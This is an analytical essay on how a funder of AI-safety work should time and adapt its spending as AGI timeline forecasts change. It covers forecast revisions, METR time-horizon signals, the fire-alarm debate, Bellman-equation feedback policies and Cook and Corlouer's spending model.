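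In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its dates again, making them slightly earlier. It added two kinds of evidence, how much AI speeds up work and the revenue of AI companies, and felt somewhat more confident. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the range of dates, the project replied that the data should narrow it on average but could easily widen it. If progress looks slower than expected, probability moves into a long tail of later dates, where it is spread over many more years.

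### What to do when forecasts move in opposite directions

In the spring of 2026, a policy tied to Kokotajlo's median would have raised spending, while the same policy tied to the Metaculus median would have cut it. The two medians are for different events, so both revisions could be right. A new system might bring automated coding closer without providing much evidence about when AI will pass the tests for a "weakly general" system. Part of the Metaculus delay is also just the median moving later as time passes.

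Some revisions reflect changes to the forecaster's methods. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top human experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the timelines model he was relying on. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives several reasons for the 2026 shift back toward earlier dates, including a switch to METR's revised set of tasks, the views of researchers at AI companies, and a finding that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from the year before. Progress slower than a scenario can still be a reason to shorten a forecast that had assumed even slower progress.

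Medians also contain noise. A reader of the update placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at his numbers, found he was nearly at Lifland's, and said his views were not very stable on reflection. Wording can matter even more, as it did in a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group, asked about every *occupation*, gave even odds within 121 years. One explanation is that the second group had just estimated dates for several individual occupations and wanted the final date to come after all of them.

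A funder should therefore treat a forecaster's new median as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, rather than simply adopt the new date. Suppose a respected forecaster has a 50% chance of moving their median 18 months earlier if timelines are short, and a 35% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the revision raises b from 40% to 49%. If another forecaster makes a similar revision after reading the same data, the funder should not count it again.

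The revisions in the table are also smaller than the gaps between forecasters. Kokotajlo moved by a year and a half, but he and Lifland still differ by two years on the same event, and forecasts of more general AI range from the early 2030s to 2050. For a funder that updates its plans with one forecaster's revisions, the choice of forecaster therefore matters more than any of the revisions.

### Which signals can separate short from long timelines?

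METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of progress. It is how long a skilled person would need for a task at which an AI system succeeds in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected the method and lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is less than a month of progress at the faster rate.

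METR says that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. That result may be nearly certain under both a short and a long timeline, which would make its likelihood ratio close to 1. Longer tasks would make the measure informative again. A true horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year of doubling every 89 days. At the slower rate, it would grow to 58 hours, or about a week and a half. Tasks that take between one week and two months could distinguish the two rates within a year.

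Even then, the funder would need to know what a seven-week time horizon implies about arrival. METR's simpler model extends current trends in computing power and algorithms, and projects near-complete automation of AI research in 2032. METR contrasts this with the AI Futures Project's faster forecasts, which depend on complete automation of coding and on AI with superhuman research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running). Steady growth in the time horizon is compatible with both. The faster forecasts would become more plausible relative to METR's if AI repeatedly chose better research directions than leading scientists, and less plausible if it kept improving at assigned tasks without learning to choose them.

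Ordinary benchmarks lose their value even sooner, because a test can help distinguish between theories only while scores are well below the maximum. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, appeared in March 2026, when the best AI system scored below 1%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, the score was 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the comparable one and does not claim that the model is AGI. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months is informative if it was unlikely under the long-timelines model. Another score of 99% will not be informative, because every theory now predicts it.

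Yudkowsky argues that even a surprising benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, and the impressive tasks that AI completes first tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that a computer could play excellent chess without general methods. He thought AlphaGo's victory at Go was stronger evidence, because DeepMind had used more general methods. By this reasoning, one method's success across many unrelated tasks should have a higher likelihood ratio than a perfect score on any one of them.

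Yudkowsky also describes a way to get the missing half of the ratio. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked for the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One named a score of 80% or more on a test of commonsense language understanding, when the best result was between 50% and 60%. He says a new method made a large advance on that test within months, though it did not reach 80%. A funder can ask the same question of people who expect long timelines. If AI then manages what they named within the two years, that would be the strongest evidence against their view.

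AI companies' measures of their own automation come closest to what a funder wants to know, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models as raters. It also decides what counts as leading and when to publish, so a funder has to consider what it would have announced if the figure had been disappointing.

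The share of the work that Claude does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, the same calculation gives a tenfold gain. Strong evidence for short timelines would be a company showing that its research now produces results several times faster with the same computing power, preferably with outsiders measuring the gain. A share that levelled off at 50% or 60%, with people still choosing the experiments, would be evidence for long timelines.

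### Will there be a fire alarm?

All of these signals are open to argument, and Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues that no unmistakable one will come for a funder to wait for. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, he says, but it makes leaving socially safe because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

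Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks no event in AI can make it common knowledge that artificial general intelligence is near, because somebody will always be able to explain the event away. His historical examples are people who should have been the first to know. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If leading experts say "decades" both when a technology is decades away and when it is two years away, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1.

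Yudkowsky's examples show that experts can be badly surprised very late in a technology's development. He picked cases where the expert was wrong and doesn't count those where the people closest to a technology saw it coming, so we can't tell from them how often such surprises happen.

In her reply, Katja Grace (2021) is agnostic about whether there will be an alarm, but argues that people rarely need one. They often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even when a fire alarm rang. Concern usually spreads in steps, with one person asking about a smell, another getting up to look, and the rest adjusting as reports come in. She cites the ozone hole and the risks of recombinant DNA, where a few worried scientists investigated ambiguous evidence and persuaded others without a single decisive event. She thinks embarrassment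 makes this process slower than it should be but does not stop it.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree most about whether evidence keeps accumulating. Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Grace expects the evidence and the public discussion of it to keep developing until AGI arrives. If Grace is right, a feedback policy can work, because it needs only signals that shift b by a few points at a time. A funder that holds its money until the danger is obvious to everyone is waiting for something that neither of them expects.

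Events since then partly support both. Yudkowsky expected prominent people to keep disagreeing, and in 2026 forecasters moved their dates in opposite directions in response to the same developments. But he also thought it would become socially acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it came. People now publish much shorter forecasts under their own names, so either arrival is close or he overestimated the social barrier. Carlsmith's experience fits neither account neatly. When he first used the language models of 2023, part of him reacted as if to a "fire alarm", although he had expected models about that good. This reaction was private, and by his own account he learned little new from it.

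Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set one off, install the detector, and make a rule about leaving the building, all at a time when caution isn't embarrassing. A funder could likewise choose a threshold for AI years ahead and commit to acting on it, but it would have to make sure that its measure stayed reliable. A funder that had chosen a METR time horizon of 100 hours as its threshold would now be relying on a measure that is unreliable above 16 hours.

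## How is a policy that reacts to evidence computed?

A rule that raises spending once METR's time horizon passes 100 hours is a crude feedback policy, because it responds to a single measurement and ignores how much money is left. The best policy has to specify a decision for every combination of remaining money and beliefs the funder might have. The standard way to find it is to work backwards. The funder first works out the best final decision for each combination, uses those results to work out the decision before it, and continues back to today.

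### The belief state as part of the funder's position

*POMDP, Systems with Changing Parameters, Adaptive Control, Model Predictive Control* (Bertsekas, 2024) defines a *state* as a summary of the past that makes everything else about the past irrelevant to later decisions. If the only news is that AI has not yet arrived, the state needs only the date, the money M and the knowledge R, because the date fixes the funder's beliefs. Once signals can arrive, two funders may reach 2030 with the same money and knowledge but different beliefs, and they should spend different amounts, so the state must also include the belief state b. It doesn't need to include how the funder came to those beliefs. A funder that reached a b of 67% through one strong signal should spend the same as an otherwise identical funder that reached it through several weak ones.

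Once the funder has chosen its spending, it can predict next year's money and knowledge. It can't predict next year's b, but it can list the possible values and give each a probability, as in the earlier example where b moved from 40% to either 67% or 25%. That is all a planner needs for the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(t, M, R, b) = max over x of [ h · Q(R′) + (1 − h) · E V(t+1, M′, R′, b′) ]

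V is the chance of success from date t onwards under the best policy. The hazard h is the chance, given b, that AI arrives at the end of this period. Primes mark next period's values. R′ is R + x^η, M′ is (1 + r)·(M − x), and b′ comes from Bayes' rule. E is the average over possible signals.

The funder chooses the amount x that maximizes the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that AI arrives now, times the chance that things go well with the knowledge built so far. The second is the chance that AI does not arrive, times the average value of the funder's next position. V(t+1) is calculated using the best spending for each b′, so the funder can choose a different amount after each signal. If it had to choose the same amount after every signal, the result would be a fixed schedule.

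### A three-period example

Suppose a funder has a budget of 1 and earns no interest. Spending x in a period adds √x units of knowledge, and the chance of success is proportional to the knowledge accumulated when AI arrives. AI is equally likely to arrive after period 2 or after period 3, and the funder may receive a signal about which after period 1. The value of a plan is the expected knowledge at arrival. If each unit of knowledge added 40 percentage points to the chance of success, a plan with a value of 1.5 would have a 60% chance of success.

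Let b be the probability of the earlier date. In period 3, if AI has not arrived, the funder spends whatever is left, because leftover money is worthless.

In period 2 the funder has an amount m. What it spends now will certainly count, but what it saves will count only if AI arrives late. It therefore maximizes

√x₂ + (1 − b) · √(m − x₂)

At the best split, an extra dollar buys the same expected knowledge in either period, so x₂ = m / (1 + (1 − b)²). The money m yields expected knowledge of √m · g(b), where g(b) = √(1 + (1 − b)²).

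In period 1 the funder doesn't yet know what b will become, but it can work out G, the average of g(b) over the possible signals. It maximizes √x₁ + G · √(1 − x₁), and the answer is

x₁ = 1 / (1 + G²), with a value of √(1 + G²)

With no signal, b stays at 50% and G is 1.118. The funder spends 0.444 in each of periods 1 and 2 and 0.111 in period 3, for a value of 1.500. With a perfect signal, b becomes 100% or 0%, g is 1 or 1.414, and G is 1.207. The funder then spends 0.407 in period 1, for a value of 1.568. A signal that is right 80% of the time moves b to 80% or 20%, so g is 1.020 or 1.281 and G is 1.150.

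Following each branch to its end confirms the result for the perfect signal. If the signal indicates the earlier date, the funder spends the remaining 0.593 in period 2 and has 0.638 + 0.770 = 1.408 units of knowledge at arrival. If it indicates the later date, the funder spends 0.297 in each of the last two periods and has 1.727 units at arrival. The average of the two outcomes is 1.568.

| Accuracy of the signal | First-period spending | Value | Share of the gain from a perfect signal |
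|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.444 | 1.500 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.443 | 1.503 | 4% |
| 80% | 0.430 | 1.524 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.420 | 1.543 | 64% |
| 100% | 0.407 | 1.568 | 100% |

First-period spending falls as the signal improves, because the funder will make better use of any money it carries over. A limit on how fast spending can grow could change that.

The value of a signal rises faster than its accuracy. A signal that is right 80% of the time is three-fifths of the way from a coin toss to certainty, but it brings only 36% of the gain from a perfect signal. A weak signal changes b a little, so the funder shifts a little money between periods 2 and 3. This shift gains almost nothing, because the old split was the best one for the old beliefs and is still close to the best one for the new beliefs. A signal that moves b twice as far makes the funder shift about twice as much money,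 and each dollar shifted gains about twice as much, so the total gain is about four times as large. In this example, the share in the last column is very nearly (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy. A funder therefore gains far more from one good signal than from several poor ones used separately, and it loses little by ignoring evidence that barely moves its beliefs.

Even the perfect signal adds only 4.5% to the value. The funder needs a lot of knowledge early whichever date is right, and the signal affects only how the funder divides what is left.

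### Re-planning every period

*Some Types of Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems* (Stuart Dreyfus, RAND, 1964) distinguishes three ways to control an uncertain process: a fixed schedule, rolling re-planning and a full feedback policy. Terms vary between authors. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) reserves "closed-loop" for control that anticipates future observations and uses "feedback" for control that only responds to past ones. By these definitions, rolling re-planning is feedback but not closed-loop.

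A re-planning funder chooses each new schedule as if no more evidence were coming. Even so, according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), it does at least as well in expectation as it would by following its original schedule. The rest of the old schedule is still an option when the funder re-plans, so it changes course only if another schedule looks better under its new beliefs. This holds after every possible signal, and therefore on average, and the same argument applies at every later date. The notes describe the result as not "terribly exciting", because a fixed schedule is often a very poor standard of comparison. A fixed schedule is a better standard for safety spending, since one based on the whole timeline distribution already allows for the years without arrival.

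The guarantee applies to the average outcome, so re-planning can still do worse in a particular case. With the 80% signal, a re-planning funder can receive an "early" signal, spend nearly everything in period 2 and then see AI arrive late. It ends with 1.54 units of knowledge, compared with 1.67 under the fixed schedule. The signal is misleading, in one direction or the other, one time in five, and the gains in the other four outweigh the losses. The guarantee also assumes that the funder updates its beliefs correctly and that re-planning costs nothing.

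In the example with a perfect signal, a re-planning funder spends 0.444 in period 1, the same as under the fixed schedule, and then divides the remaining 0.556 optimally. This gives a value of 1.566, so the funder gets about 98% of the possible gain from reacting. The funder's only mistake is spending 0.444 instead of 0.407 in period 1, and the loss is small because the two amounts are close.

Bar-Shalom and Tse ran a harder test in which the controller does not know how strongly its own actions affect the system. It has two periods to hold a quantity near zero while a known force pushes it away. For each of seven versions of the problem, they simulated every method 10,000 times and searched for the best possible first action. In six of the seven, the loss from re-planning was less than 5% above the optimum, and in five of those six it was less than 1% above. They attribute the small gap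 partly to the short horizon, which leaves a controller little time to use what it learns. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, also gives an example in which re-planning comes close to full re-optimization and does much better than an unchanged policy.

### Planning for the median date

A simpler shortcut is to replace the timeline distribution with one date, such as the median, and make the plan that would be best if that date were certain. The funder can still revise the date every year. Control engineers call this *certainty-equivalent* planning. Like rolling re-planning, it leaves out what the funder will learn later. It also leaves out the funder's current uncertainty about the date, which rolling re-planning includes by using the whole distribution in every plan.

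In one family of problems this loses nothing. Suppose the ideal level of spending is an unknown number θ, and the loss from spending u is the square of the gap between them. The expected loss is

E[(u − θ)²] = (u − mean of θ)² + variance of θ

No choice of u changes the variance, so the best choice is the mean of θ, as it would be if θ were known to equal its mean. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 extended this result to plans over many periods, in which today's position depends linearly on yesterday's and the loss is quadratic. Bar-Shalom and Tse count this among the few problems with unpredictable events that anyone has solved exactly.

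The deadline problem differs because knowledge has diminishing returns and the unknown date determines which periods' spending counts. In the three-period example with two equally likely dates, either date can serve as the median. A funder that plans for the earlier date spends half its budget in each of the first two periods and has nothing left if AI comes late, which gives a value of 1.414. A funder that plans for the later date spends a third in each period, which gives 1.443. The best fixed schedule gives 1.500, more than either plan.

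A signal helps, but a funder that plans for a single date treats every signal as if it were certain. The certainty-equivalent funder in the table starts by assuming the later date and switches to whichever date the signal indicates.

| Plan | No signal | 60% accurate | 80% accurate | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed schedule | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 1.443 | 1.447 | 1.505 | 1.563 |
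| Rolling re-planning | 1.500 | 1.503 | 1.524 | 1.566 |
| Full feedback policy | 1.500 | 1.503 | 1.524 | 1.568 |

With the 60% signal, the funder that reacts this way does worse than one that never reacts. According to the lecture notes, such cases exist, but certainty-equivalent control often performs well. A funder that spends the right amount in the first period, 0.444, can also do worse than the fixed schedule if it reads too much into the evidence. If it then treats the signal as certain, it beats the fixed schedule only when the signal is right at least about 75% of the time. Overreaction to weak signals, which Augenblick and colleagues found in an experiment and in markets, could therefore cancel the whole benefit of a feedback policy.

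Planning for a single date works better as the uncertainty shrinks. Klinger (1966), in *Continuous control with stochastic stopping time*, studied systems that stop at a random moment and showed that the problem becomes the ordinary one with a known end date as the variance of the stopping time goes to zero. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) shows that, when noise is small, a controller that repeatedly solves the noise-free problem from its current position falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks with the fourth power of the noise. Halving the noise cuts the shortfall to about a sixteenth. But both results concern small uncertainty, so they are little help to a funder whose interval for AI arrival, like Ord's, runs from 3 years to 100.

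### When the belief state is too large

The three-period example needs only one number for beliefs and has a formula for every step. In a realistic problem, the planner has to compute V for each combination of money, knowledge and beliefs. If each of d quantities can take n values, there are n^d combinations, so the number grows exponentially with d. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. The 2009 lecture notes give the example of ten queues that hold up to 20 jobs each, which have about 10 trillion combinations.

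Suppose the funder's planner distinguishes 50 levels of money and 50 of knowledge, and records probabilities in steps of 5%. With two theories about timelines, there are 21 possible beliefs and 52,500 combinations of money, knowledge and belief at each date, which a laptop can handle easily. With ten theories, there are about 10 million possible beliefs and 25 billion combinations. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming* lists problems as intractable in general when the controller cannot see the whole state.

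Planners therefore approximate, and one way is to compress the beliefs. Bar-Shalom and Tse keep only the average of each unknown and a measure of how the unknowns vary together. With this summary, a problem with six unknown parameters and 20 periods took about 45 seconds on a 1970s mainframe. For timelines, a planner could similarly keep only a median and a spread. This could mislead a funder whose distribution has two peaks, because a funder who thinks arrival is likely around either 2029 or 2050 would look the same as one who expects 2038, give or take a decade.

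Another approximation, called *rollout*, starts from a simple rule, such as spending 5% of the remaining money each year. The planner picks a possible amount for this year, simulates many futures in which the funder follows the 5% rule from next year on, and records how often the outcome is good. After doing the same for other amounts, the planner chooses the one that leads to good outcomes most often, and repeats the process a year later. The lecture notes show that the resulting policy does at least as well as the rule it started from, provided the simulations estimate these frequencies accurately. A funder considering several simple rules can use the best of them at each position as the starting point, and the result will do at least as well as any of them.

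Unlike re-planning, rollout can partly account for later learning, because its base rule can respond to beliefs. For instance, the rule might spend 8% when b is above one half and 4% otherwise, and the simulated futures then include those responses. Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions, and the notes refer to an example where this happens.

### Spending that produces evidence

So far the signal has been free and has arrived regardless of what the funder did. In practice, some spending produces evidence. For example, a funder that pays for longer tasks in METR's time-horizon tests may find out which timeline model is right. Developers may also be able to use the same tests to find dangerous behaviour before they release a system.

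The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called the general problem *dual control*, because an action can change both the system and what the controller will know about it. In the Bellman equation, the funder now also chooses an amount y for evaluation and forecasting, and the probability of each value of b′ depends on y. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) distinguishes accidental learning, a by-product of actions taken for other reasons, from deliberate probing.

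In the fourth of the seven versions of Bar-Shalom and Tse's test, the controller's initial information implies that its action is as likely to push the quantity up as down, so the average effect is zero. A re-planning controller therefore calculates no benefit from acting. It does nothing in the first period, gets no information about the direction of its effect, and so does nothing in the second period either. Its average cost is 24.10, and certainty-equivalent control fails in the same way with the same cost. The best policy probes by making a sizeable move in the first period, mainly to see what happens, and then corrects in the second, which reduces the average cost to 17.60.

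Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less, because a large action with an uncertain effect makes the outcome more uncertain. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this restraint *caution*. In one version the certainty-equivalent action is 2.53 and the best one is 1.63. Caution outweighed probing in every version except the one with the unknown direction. Their approximate method, which takes both into account, clearly beat re-planning in that version but did slightly worse in the other six. The advantage of a more elaborate method therefore depends on whether the controller would learn enough without trying. The course notes in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) describe the conflict as a paradox, since good control requires small actions and good estimation requires large ones. Planners have to compute the best compromise numerically because there is no formula for it.

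Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for a class of linear systems, certainty-equivalent control is optimal if and only if actions cannot affect what the controller learns. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence, and Separation Revisited* (2023), Derpich and Yüksel found a subtle error in the proof and gave a counterexample, so the two conditions are less closely linked than control theorists had long believed.

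*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a controller loses over a long period by failing to probe. In its model, each reading is the hidden quantity multiplied by the controller's action, plus noise, so an action of zero produces only noise. A certainty-equivalent controller with a low estimate of the quantity takes small actions, and the weak readings that result give it little evidence for revising that estimate. If the readings are uninformative enough, no policy beats the best fixed plan by more than a limited amount, however long the process runs. If they are moderately informative, certainty-equivalent control still gains only a limited amount, but a policy that sometimes takes a larger action just to learn achieves a gain that grows in proportion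 to the length of the process. If they are very informative, the gain from certainty-equivalent control also keeps growing.

The proofs cover a single hidden quantity and are not about funders, but the same trap could arise in grantmaking. A funder that doubts short timelines may pay for few of the tests that could show it to be wrong, so its doubts persist for lack of evidence.

The three-period example shows roughly what evidence is worth. Suppose the funder can buy a signal at the start that adds nothing to safety knowledge. Every value in the example is proportional to the square root of the budget, so the funder should pay up to 8.4% of its budget for a perfect signal, 3.1% for one that is right 80% of the time, and 0.4% for one that is right 60% of the time. If the signal instead comes from evaluation work that also adds to safety knowledge, the funder should prefer that work to ordinary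 research in period 1 even if it yields up to 11% less knowledge with a perfect signal, or up to 3.7% less with the 80% signal.

A funder that uses rolling re-planning would never make any of these purchases, because it chooses each schedule as if no evidence were coming, so money spent on a forecast looks wasted. The funder can correct this without solving the full problem by deciding on the purchase separately, comparing the expected results of re-planning with and without the signal. If a perfect signal costs 5% of the budget, a funder that buys it and then re-plans can expect 1.527, compared with 1.500 if it doesn't buy the signal.

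## How much does reacting gain in models of AI safety spending?

In the three-period example, a perfect signal about the arrival date improved the expected result by only 4.5%, but the numbers were invented for simplicity. Cook and Corlouer tried to use realistic ones in their October 2022 model. Their program produces a fixed schedule, so most of their results concern how fast to spend. Only two parts are about reacting: a fire alarm shortly before AGI, and a December 2022 extension in which Cook lets the funder change its mind about timelines.

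### The October 2022 model

The full model takes the deadline equations and gives the funder two things to buy. *Research* covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. *Influence* is control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the two stocks change as follows:

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

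dI/dt = x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 · c(t) − 0.25·I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence fades at 25% a year, so half of it is gone in under three years. The term I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a funder that already has some, and c(t) falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

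The two stocks combine into *preparedness*:

S = (0.6·R^0.3 + 0.4·I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Under this formula, more research can partly make up for less influence, and more influence for less research. The S-shaped curve then converts preparedness into a chance of success. The funder maximizes the chance of success averaged over the timeline distribution, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. A success in 2100 therefore counts for 21% as much as a success in 2022. Cook and Corlouer call this discounted average *utility*.

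Users can set about 40 inputs. The program then solves the equations numerically and searches for a better schedule, but the one it finds may not be the best.

### Recommended spending

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three median AGI arrival dates with three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The S-curve is also less steep when the problem is harder. Each cell below shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend per year from 2022 to 2030, with the gain in utility over spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever in brackets.

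| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.85%) | 5–9% (1.55%) |

The last row shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. For the hard case with a 2050 median, they give 5%, 6.5% and 9%. For the medium case with a 2040 median, they put the gain at "around 30%" in their discussion, twice the figure in their table.

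An early median is a reason for fast spending at every level of difficulty. The effect of difficulty depends on the median. With a 2030 median, a harder problem is a reason to spend faster, because the funder has only a few years to reach the steep part of the curve. With later medians, it is a reason to save.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that this was too slow. The conclusion depends on the model. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, where leftover money keeps some value after AGI, donors never spend more than 5% a year.

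The gains in the table come from choosing a better schedule at the start, so they don't measure the value of reacting. They are also relative gains within a model where about nine-tenths of the chance of success comes from this one funder's endowment. Utility is 0.317 with the best-guess inputs and falls to 0.031 with a thousandth of the money.

Cook and Corlouer ask users to enter their beliefs about the cases in which the funder's work makes a difference, leaving out those in which AGI goes well or badly regardless. This does not change the best schedule, but it makes the percentage gains larger. Suppose a better schedule raises the chance of success from 28% to 32% in the cases that the funder can affect, a relative gain of 14%. If those are half of all cases, and AGI goes well regardless in another quarter, the overall chance rises from 39% to 41%, a relative gain of 5%.

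### A schedule for uncertain inputs

Each cell of the table treats Cook's guesses as known values. In an appendix added in November 2022, Cook and Corlouer report a *Monte Carlo* test, in which they drew nearly all the inputs at random many times and looked for the spending rule with the best average result. The best constant rate was 4–6% of capital a year, split equally between research and influence. When the rate could change once, the best rule was about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% after that.

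These rates are much lower than most of those in the table, and the constant 4% rate, which was the poor baseline there, is at the edge of the best range here. So a funder that doubts its inputs has much less reason to think 4% is a serious mistake, although 3% or less still looks too low. The test used few samples, and its appendix describes the results as preliminary.

Returns on capital are random in this test, so a rule to spend 5% of capital responds to the markets, though not to news about AI.

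### The modelled fire alarm

In the October model, the only news about AI is the alarm. Until it sounds, the funder follows a spending schedule that depends only on the date. The alarm tells the funder exactly how much time is left, and the funder then spends a set fraction of its money at a constant rate until AGI arrives. The research and influence bought in this last interval count towards preparedness. This is a very simple feedback policy, with one possible signal and one response.

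To estimate the length of the interval, Cook and Corlouer imagine that the leading lab has built AGI but is holding it back because of safety concerns, and ask how far behind a less careful lab would be. They guess half a year, with a 90% interval from one month to two years. They expect that the funder could use only a tenth of its money in that time, because selling investments and arranging payments take time and the funder may doubt that the alarm is real.

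| Alarm | Money spent after it | Gain in utility over no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10% | 36% |
| One year | 20% | 56% |

These gains would raise utility from the base of 0.317 to about 0.43 and 0.49. They are surprisingly large for what the alarm seems to provide. In the same set of tests, starting with 50% more money raises utility by only 22%, so the chance to spend a tenth of the fund at the right moment apparently raises utility more than starting with 50% more money does.

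### How much of that gain is information?

Most of the gain from the alarm probably comes from extra time. In the equations, the timeline distribution gives the date of the alarm, and AGI follows six months or a year later. Cook and Corlouer's instructions tell users to enter a timeline for the alarm instead of one for AGI, but their comparison appears to change only the alarm's settings and leave the timeline the same. If so, the funder with an alarm gets six more months to work before AGI, and would gain from them even if it didn't know they were the last. Influence and research also stop fading between the alarm and AGI, which at the usual rate preserves about 12% of the funder's influence over six months.

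The two alarms in the table support this reading. Spending 10% of the money in six months is the same rate as spending 20% in a year, so the alarms differ only in how long the funder can spend at that rate. The extra time under the longer alarm accounts for the whole increase from 36% to 56%.

Information matters to the funder only if it changes what the funder does. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the funder is already spending about 12% of its capital a year, and the alarm raises this to 20%, or 1.67 times as much. Cook and Corlouer expect money to buy little so late, when there may be panic and only a few people inside the leading lab can do useful research, so they lower the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 and the exponent on influence spending from 0.2 to 0.1. With these values, the faster spending adds 2.6% to the research done in the final interval and 5% to the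 influence gained. In several of the cases with a 2030 median, the alarm would even reduce the spending rate, because the funder is already spending 25% to 35% a year under its schedule.

With an exponent of 0.05, a funder able to spend everything in the last six months would do only a little better. It would spend at nearly 17 times its usual rate but produce only 15% more research in that interval. With the ordinary exponent of 0.3, it would produce 2.3 times as much as at its usual rate. The value of keeping money for an alarm therefore depends mostly on this exponent, which nobody has measured.

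The low exponents also cause a mathematical problem, because changing the unit of money changes the ordinary and post-alarm money terms by different factors. If the funder spends $400 million a year on research and counts in millions, the money term is 6.0 in ordinary times and 1.35 after the alarm, before any allowance for the research already done. If it counts in billions, the same spending gives 0.76 in ordinary times and 0.96 after the alarm, so late spending looks better than early spending only because the unit changed. A reader pointed out this error after the model appeared. Cook replied that the main results include no spending after an alarm, and that a later version could keep the ordinary exponent and multiply it by a constant. The table of nine cases is therefore unaffected, but the figures of 36% and 56% are unreliable.

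Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the prospect of an alarm raises spending before the alarm sounds, since one might expect the funder to save for it. They suggest that an alarm acts like a larger starting endowment, which also makes it best to spend faster. Another explanation is that, under their inputs, money saved for the alarm buys very little, while research done beforehand makes research after the alarm more productive. Doubling the existing stock of research multiplies the amount done after the alarm by 1.23.

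The Monte Carlo appendix suggests the opposite effect. Spending there has the same returns before and after the alarm, and according to the appendix, the best schedules would probably spend money faster if none were spent after an alarm. So an alarm may speed up or slow down earlier spending, depending on what money can buy at the end.

The model also assumes that the alarm is certain to sound. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* presents a related model for funders of other causes, and one of its examples gives only a 50% chance of a year's warning. With a 50% chance of an alarm, the gain in Cook and Corlouer's model would be at most half as large.

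### A complete change of mind

Cook's December 2022 extension comes closer to modelling a funder whose forecast changes. It has two timeline models, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one, taken from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. A funder that gives them equal credence has a median of 2030 and puts a one-in-four chance on arrival after 2041.

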